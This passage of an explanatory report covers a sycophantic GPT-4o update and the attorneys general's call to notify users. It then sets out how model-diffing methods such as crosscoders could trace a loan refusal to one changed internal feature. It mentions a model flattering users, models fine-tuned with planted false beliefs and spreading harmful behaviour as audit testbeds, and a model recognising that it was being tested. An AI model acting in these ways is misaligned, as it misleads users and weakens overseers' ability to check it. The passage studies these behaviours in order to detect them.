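In December 2025, a group of American Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, and cited OpenAI's account of the update. They asked the companies to log such incidents publicly and to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who had been exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. The coalition had 42 members and wanted commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025).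 Neither the letter nor OpenAI's posts mentions any provider that had notified individual users of a change in a model's behaviour.

The case for a public notice is strongest if the aim is to inform people about the update's effects. OpenAI could not know whose decisions the update had changed, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A personal message might lead someone to blame the model for a decision she would have made anyway. To find the worst conversations, OpenAI would also have to search users' private chats, which many users might not want.

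But the attorneys general asked about exposure, which is much easier to establish. A public post reaches people who follow AI news, and Dana may not be one of them. She may still be relying on the advice, and a flattered user has little reason to suspect that anything went wrong. Looking for dissatisfied users is therefore also a poor way to find people like her. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that search past conversations for signs that a user's mood has soured. Conversations with those signs are about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour, but the search could miss Dana's because her mood improved.

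OpenAI could have avoided both the search and the guesswork by attaching a label to every reply from the withdrawn version: "This reply came from a version of GPT-4o that we withdrew because it was too agreeable." To do this, OpenAI would need only a record of which version wrote each reply. The label would also appear on millions of harmless recipes and translations, and some people would learn to ignore it. It would give Dana a reason to ask the question about her savings again before Friday.

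## Model diffing, which shows what fine-tuning changed inside a model

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two versions of a model to find what training changed, so nobody has to guess in advance which behaviour to test. OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the sycophancy in the April update to GPT-4o because none of them measured it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that model diffing could have flagged the update before release. If an applicant is refused, a paired re-run of her application on the old and new models shows whether the new model changed her result. Model diffing might help to show which change inside the model was responsible.

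### One dictionary for two models

In their résumé experiment, Karvonen and Marks edited a model's activations, which are lists of numbers. A single number in a list rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list, called features, that appear with a particular kind of text, such as apologies or mentions of debt.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a small network that finds features in two models at once. It works as follows:

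1. Both models read the same text $x$, and the software records their activations at one layer, $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$.
2. An encoder converts the two lists into a single set of feature strengths, $f_i(x)$. A feature with a strength of zero is inactive.
3. A decoder rebuilds both models' activations from these strengths. Each feature $i$ has one direction (its pattern of numbers) in the old model, $d_i^{\text{old}}$, and another in the new model, $d_i^{\text{new}}$.
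4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones and few features are active on any one text.

The rebuilt activations of the new model are

$$\hat h_{\text{new}}(x) = b_{\text{new}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{new}},$$

where $b_{\text{new}}$ is a constant, and the old model has the same formula with its own directions. Training minimises the average over many texts of

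$$\bigl\|h_{\text{old}}-\hat h_{\text{old}}\bigr\|^2 + \bigl\|h_{\text{new}}-\hat h_{\text{new}}\bigr\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\Bigl(\bigl\|d_i^{\text{old}}\bigr\|+\bigl\|d_i^{\text{new}}\bigr\|\Bigr).$$

The first two terms penalise errors in rebuilding each model's activations. The last term penalises active features, more heavily if their directions are long, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

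Suppose the activations had only two numbers, and a loan file produced (2, 1) in the old model and (2, 4) in the new one. Two features would rebuild both lists exactly. A "debt" feature would have the direction (2, 1) in both models, and a "frequent moves" feature would have the direction (0, 0) in the old model and (0, 3) in the new one.

To classify a feature, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

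$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{old}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}.$$

A value near 0.5 means both models share the feature, a value near 1 means training added it, and a value near 0 means training removed it. Here "debt" scores 0.5 and "frequent moves" scores 1. Training can also alter a shared feature. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes shared features that training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected.

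Lindsey and colleagues called their own comparisons of models very preliminary, and many of the features they found made no sense to them.

### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 adds a direction of length 2 to the new model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the old model's. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, minimizing the sum of error and penalty shortens each direction by up to $\lambda/2$, or 0.4. The new model's direction keeps a length of 1.6, but the old model's shrinks to zero. The feature then scores 1, although the old model had it too.

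The crosscoder can also represent one shared feature as two separate ones. A single feature with a direction of length 2 in each model incurs the same penalty as two features that each have a direction of length 2 in only one model, so training does not favor the single feature.

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, with the version its developer had fine-tuned for chat. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them failed a check called Latent Scaling. This check finds the multiple of a feature's direction in the chat version that best explains each model's activations, then divides the original model's multiple by the chat version's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is new in the chat version, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models.

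They recommend replacing the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active across a batch of texts. Because this rule doesn't penalise length directly, it doesn't push weak directions to zero. Most of the features it marked as new passed the check.

Neither fix can distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that it shifted. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, therefore recommends treating supposedly new features as hypotheses. A lender that finds a seemingly new "frequent moves" feature can't conclude that the old model ignored address history, because that model may have represented it differently.

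### Narrow fine-tuning and Delta-Crosscoder

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change a model's activations only slightly and on few texts. Representing such a change does little to reduce a crosscoder's average squared error. For example, if a shared feature adds a pattern of length 1 on every tenth token, including it lowers the error by 0.1. A changed feature that adds a pattern of length 3 on one token in a thousand lowers it by only 0.009, even though it may determine the decision when it appears. When the number of active features is limited, training therefore favors the shared feature.

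Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for explaining the difference between the models:

$$L_\Delta = \Bigl\|\bigl(h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}\bigr) - \sum_{i\in U} f_i(x)\bigl(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}}\bigr)\Bigr\|^2.$$

They set aside 20% of the features for what the models have in common. Only the other 80%, the set $U$, can reduce the new term. To make the change appear more often in the training text, they also had the old model answer 100,000 prompts and the new model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on the results.

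They tested the method on ten models with known changes that researchers had planted through fine-tuning:

| Planted change | Number of models |
|---|---|
| **False beliefs about an abortion vote in Kansas or about baking cakes** | 2 |
| **Hinting at the word "gold" without saying it** | 1 |
| **A preference for cats, learned from lists of numbers** | 1 |
| **Harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the training topic (finance, medicine or extreme sports)** | 6 |

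Kassem and colleagues counted a method as successful on a model if strengthening or weakening a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected and the texts that activated the feature fitted the planted change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder that reserves features only for what the models share succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four at one setting and on four or five at another, where the paper's count doesn't match its list.

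To check for false alarms, they also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every unshared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

In one of the cake tests, the researchers strengthened the changed feature in the original model, which had no fine-tuning on false facts. The original model then agreed with the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The fine-tuning apparently made the model use something it could already represent.

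A simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, does about as well as Delta-Crosscoder at identifying what the fine-tuning was about. It averages the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text and translates the result into words. An AI agent then uses those words as clues while it questions the models. The simpler method roughly matched Delta-Crosscoder on the false beliefs and the harmful behaviour, tied with it on "gold" and beat it on the preference for cats. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for the simpler method instead of running it under the same conditions.

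*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens on ordinary web text, rather than their activations, and lists the tokens that the new model most often favours. For example, a model that has learned about cakes gives extra weight to "cake" even in unrelated passages. The method outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of training data tested. In models with planted biases, it found more than a third of the biases in a single pass.

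A lender that only wants a general description of an update may therefore not need a crosscoder. For a single applicant, a crosscoder has the advantage of measuring how active each feature is on her file and giving the lender a direction to remove.

### Models with different designs

A lender that changes provider may replace a Llama model with a Qwen model, whose activations come in lists of a different length and which divides text into different tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the crosscoder to such pairs by matching up stretches of text. Their version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the features in advance into a set $A$ for one model, a set $B$ for the other and a shared set $S$. It minimises

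$$\bigl\|h_A-\hat h_A^{\,A\cup S}\bigr\|^2+\bigl\|h_B-\hat h_B^{\,B\cup S}\bigr\|^2$$

plus an auxiliary term. The superscripts show which features may help to rebuild each model's activations. A feature in set $A$ plays no part in rebuilding model $B$, so training has no incentive to make it a shared one.

When the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for claiming American superiority. Comparing OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers accordingly.

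They also ran a simulation with 2,048 known features, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. The new version recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually wrongly marked more features as exclusive. They consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The extra mistakes matter more when a lender explains a refusal, because each one could give an applicant a false explanation.

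### From a changed feature to one loan decision

None of these papers traces a change inside a model to a decision about one person, but a lender could combine their methods to try. Suppose a lender fine-tunes a language model on recent defaults. The model reads each applicant's file and gives scores to "Approve" and "Refuse". The lender subtracts the second score from the first and approves the loan if the result is above zero.

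Nadia earns €38,000, owes €9,000, has a six-year credit history and has lived at three addresses in two years. The old model gives her file +0.8 and the new one gives it −0.6. The paired re-run has already established that the change of model cost her the loan. To look for the part of the change that was responsible, the lender takes these steps:

1. It trains a crosscoder on both models, selects the features that changed, and labels each one by reading the texts on which it is most active.
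2. It runs Nadia's file through the new model, and also through the old one, because the crosscoder calculates feature strengths from both. It notes which changed features are active.
3. For each active one, it replaces the feature's effect in the new model with its effect in the old model:

$$h'_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{new}} - f_i(x)\bigl(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}}\bigr).$$

4. It lets the remaining layers of the new model finish the calculation, and compares the decision with the old model's.

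In the earlier example with two numbers, removing "frequent moves" turns (2, 4) back into (2, 1). A feature that fine-tuning added disappears, and one that it amplified returns to its old level.

The lender gets these results for Nadia:

| Changed feature | Strength on her file | Score after removal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None removed** | | −0.6 | Refused |
| **"Temporary contract"** | 0 | −0.6 | Refused |
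| **No clear label** | 3.0 | −0.6 | Refused |
| **"Existing debt"** | 1.1 | −0.4 | Refused |
| **"Frequent moves"** | 2.0 | +0.3 | Approved |

"Temporary contract" is inactive, so the lender has no evidence that it was involved. The feature without a label is the most active, but removing it has no effect. "Existing debt" lowered her score by 0.2, which was not enough to cause the refusal on its own. Only removing "frequent moves" reverses the refusal. The lender can tell Nadia that the new model would have approved her without this change, but not that it was the only relevant change, because removing it still leaves her score 0.5 below the old model's.

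A large internal change often has little to do with the result, so the unlabelled feature may not be unusual. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on translation, question answering and judging whether a review is positive. The layers that changed most were largely different from those with the most components that mattered for the task.

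The lender should also test the feature in the other direction, by adding its effect to the old model. If Nadia's score from that model falls from +0.8 to −0.1, the change in this feature was enough by itself to cause a refusal. If her score falls just to +0.2, the feature mattered only in combination with other changes.

The lender also needs a control, because almost any disturbance might reverse a borderline decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that edits to activations can affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways. For comparison, the lender could remove features that fine-tuning didn't change but that have effects of similar size. If many of these removals also got Nadia approved, the result for "frequent moves" would mean little. Li and colleagues used a similar control and found that disrupting the connections they had identified as important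 did much more damage than disrupting the same number of random ones.

The removal test can't replace the paired re-run, because removing a feature from the new model creates a third model that the lender never used instead of restoring the old one. Suppose another applicant, Omar, scores −0.3 under the old model and −0.5 under the new one, and removing "frequent moves" from the new model raises his score to +0.4. The feature was decisive in the new model, but he would have been refused under the old one too, so the update didn't change his outcome.

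### What can go wrong with the removal test

The label may be wrong even if the feature caused the refusal. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many texts and to mix several meanings. The feature labeled "frequent moves" might also be active on files from students or people with foreign phone numbers. To check, the lender could change Nadia's file to show a single address and see whether the feature becomes inactive. If it stays active, the lender can still say that an internal change reversed her result, but shouldn't tell her that her moves were the reason.

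Features can also substitute for each other. Suppose the new model has separate features for frequent moves and short tenancies, and a third applicant's file activates both:

| Removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | −0.6 | Refused |
| **"Frequent moves"** | −0.5 | Refused |
| **"Short tenancy"** | −0.5 | Refused |
| **Both** | +0.7 | Approved |

A lender that tested one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a complete causal account requires testing every combination, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ components. With 20 active features, that is more than a million runs for one applicant. A lender could first remove all the changed features together and then try smaller groups, but it might still miss some combinations.

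The number of features also depends on the crosscoder. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model that reinforcement learning had taught to call software tools. With a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, strengthening a single feature raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its best result, a rise of 70 points. If one crosscoder produces an explanation for Nadia with one feature and another produces one with 33, the first may be simpler partly because of the crosscoder's design.

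Crosscoders also miss part of the change. Minder and colleagues took the original Gemma's activations at a middle layer, swapped in everything their crosscoder had captured of the chat version, and let the chat version finish the calculation. This closed 59% of the gap between the two versions' output probabilities over whole responses. Swapping in the part the crosscoder had missed instead closed slightly more. The crosscoder did better near the start of a response, closing 78% of the gap over the second to tenth tokens, but this figure excludes the first token, which would contain the decision if the model answered only "Approve" or "Refuse". If no removal reverses a refusal, the responsible change may be one that the crosscoder never captured.

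The lender should subtract a feature from the model's real activations instead of replacing them with the crosscoder's rebuilt version. Shportko and colleagues found that replacement alone, without changing any feature, raised their trained model's correct tool choices from 19% to 50%, on average across 48 crosscoders. If the lender rebuilt the model's activations for Nadia's application, the rebuilding itself could reverse her refusal, and the lender could wrongly attribute the reversal to the feature it had removed.

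### Methods that link changes to particular inputs

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test for Nadia. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that processes every token separately. The researchers put the old model's MLPs into the new model and trained an adapter, a set of corrections that runs beside them, to make the result behave like the new model again. Each feature in the adapter is active only on inputs where fine-tuning changed what the MLPs calculate.

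They applied this to two pairs of models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, in which the newer version had learned to reason at length. In the smaller pair, they traced the habit of writing words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features from the adapter shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the new model itself, rather than in the imitation, also shortened its responses.

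A lender could train an adapter on its own two models, see which corrections are active on Nadia's file and switch them off. But for the smaller pair of models, the imitation's most likely next token differed from the real new model's 9% to 14% of the time, depending on how many features were active, so the lender would first have to check that the imitation also refuses Nadia. Switching off every correction wouldn't restore the old model, because the parts outside the MLPs would still come from the new one.

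Many of the features would also make poor explanations. An AI judge classed about 48% of them as general language features, such as ones for punctuation or common words, and only 9% as related to reasoning. The labels worked best on the texts that activated a feature most strongly. Another model used the labels to recognise such texts with a score of 0.82–0.84, where guessing scores 0.5. On randomly chosen texts that activated the feature, the score fell to 0.69–0.73. If the "frequent moves" feature were only weakly active on an applicant's file, its label would be less reliable for her.

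Another approach is to remove part of the update from the model's weights. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, split an update into a few dominant directions and a remainder. The dominant part produced most of the visible change in behaviour. The remainder did little by itself, but training restricted to the dominant part did not reproduce the full result. A lender could run Nadia's file through the model with either part removed, but it would have to explain to her what a "dominant direction" in the weights is.

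Other recent work describes how a model changed without explaining individual results. Diff Mining calculates a difference in scores for each passage, then pools the differences. For Nadia's file, the difference for "Approve" and "Refuse" is the drop from +0.8 to −0.6, which the lender already knows from the paired re-run. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI model to propose differences between two versions' answers to related prompts, and another to test them on new answers. In trials with 36 planted personas, the method identified the right persona every time. A lender could use it to learn that the new version is harsher towards people who move often, but not whether that changed Nadia's outcome.

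### Access to both models

The crosscoder and the removal test need activations from both versions of the model. A lender that rents its model usually can't see activations, so it would need the provider to run the test, using Nadia's file and the lender's exact instructions. Diff Mining needs only the two versions' scores for possible next tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes methods that work from written answers alone. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) judges the descriptions these methods produce partly by whether the descriptions predict behaviour on new data. Such a description could suggest why Nadia's result changed, but the lender couldn't check it with the removal test, because it would have nothing to remove.

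Most of these experiments used much smaller models than those behind widely used chatbots. The ten models used to test Delta-Crosscoder had one to nine billion parameters, and researchers had deliberately given each a distinctive change. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that such models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic has also used model diffing on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to follow how it came to recognise during training that it was being tested.

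Before relying on the removal test, a lender could try it on a change it made deliberately. It could fine-tune a copy of its model to penalise frequent moves, then run thousands of past applications through both versions to see whose decisions flipped. It could then count how often removing the feature restored the old decision for those people, and how often it changed the result for anyone else.
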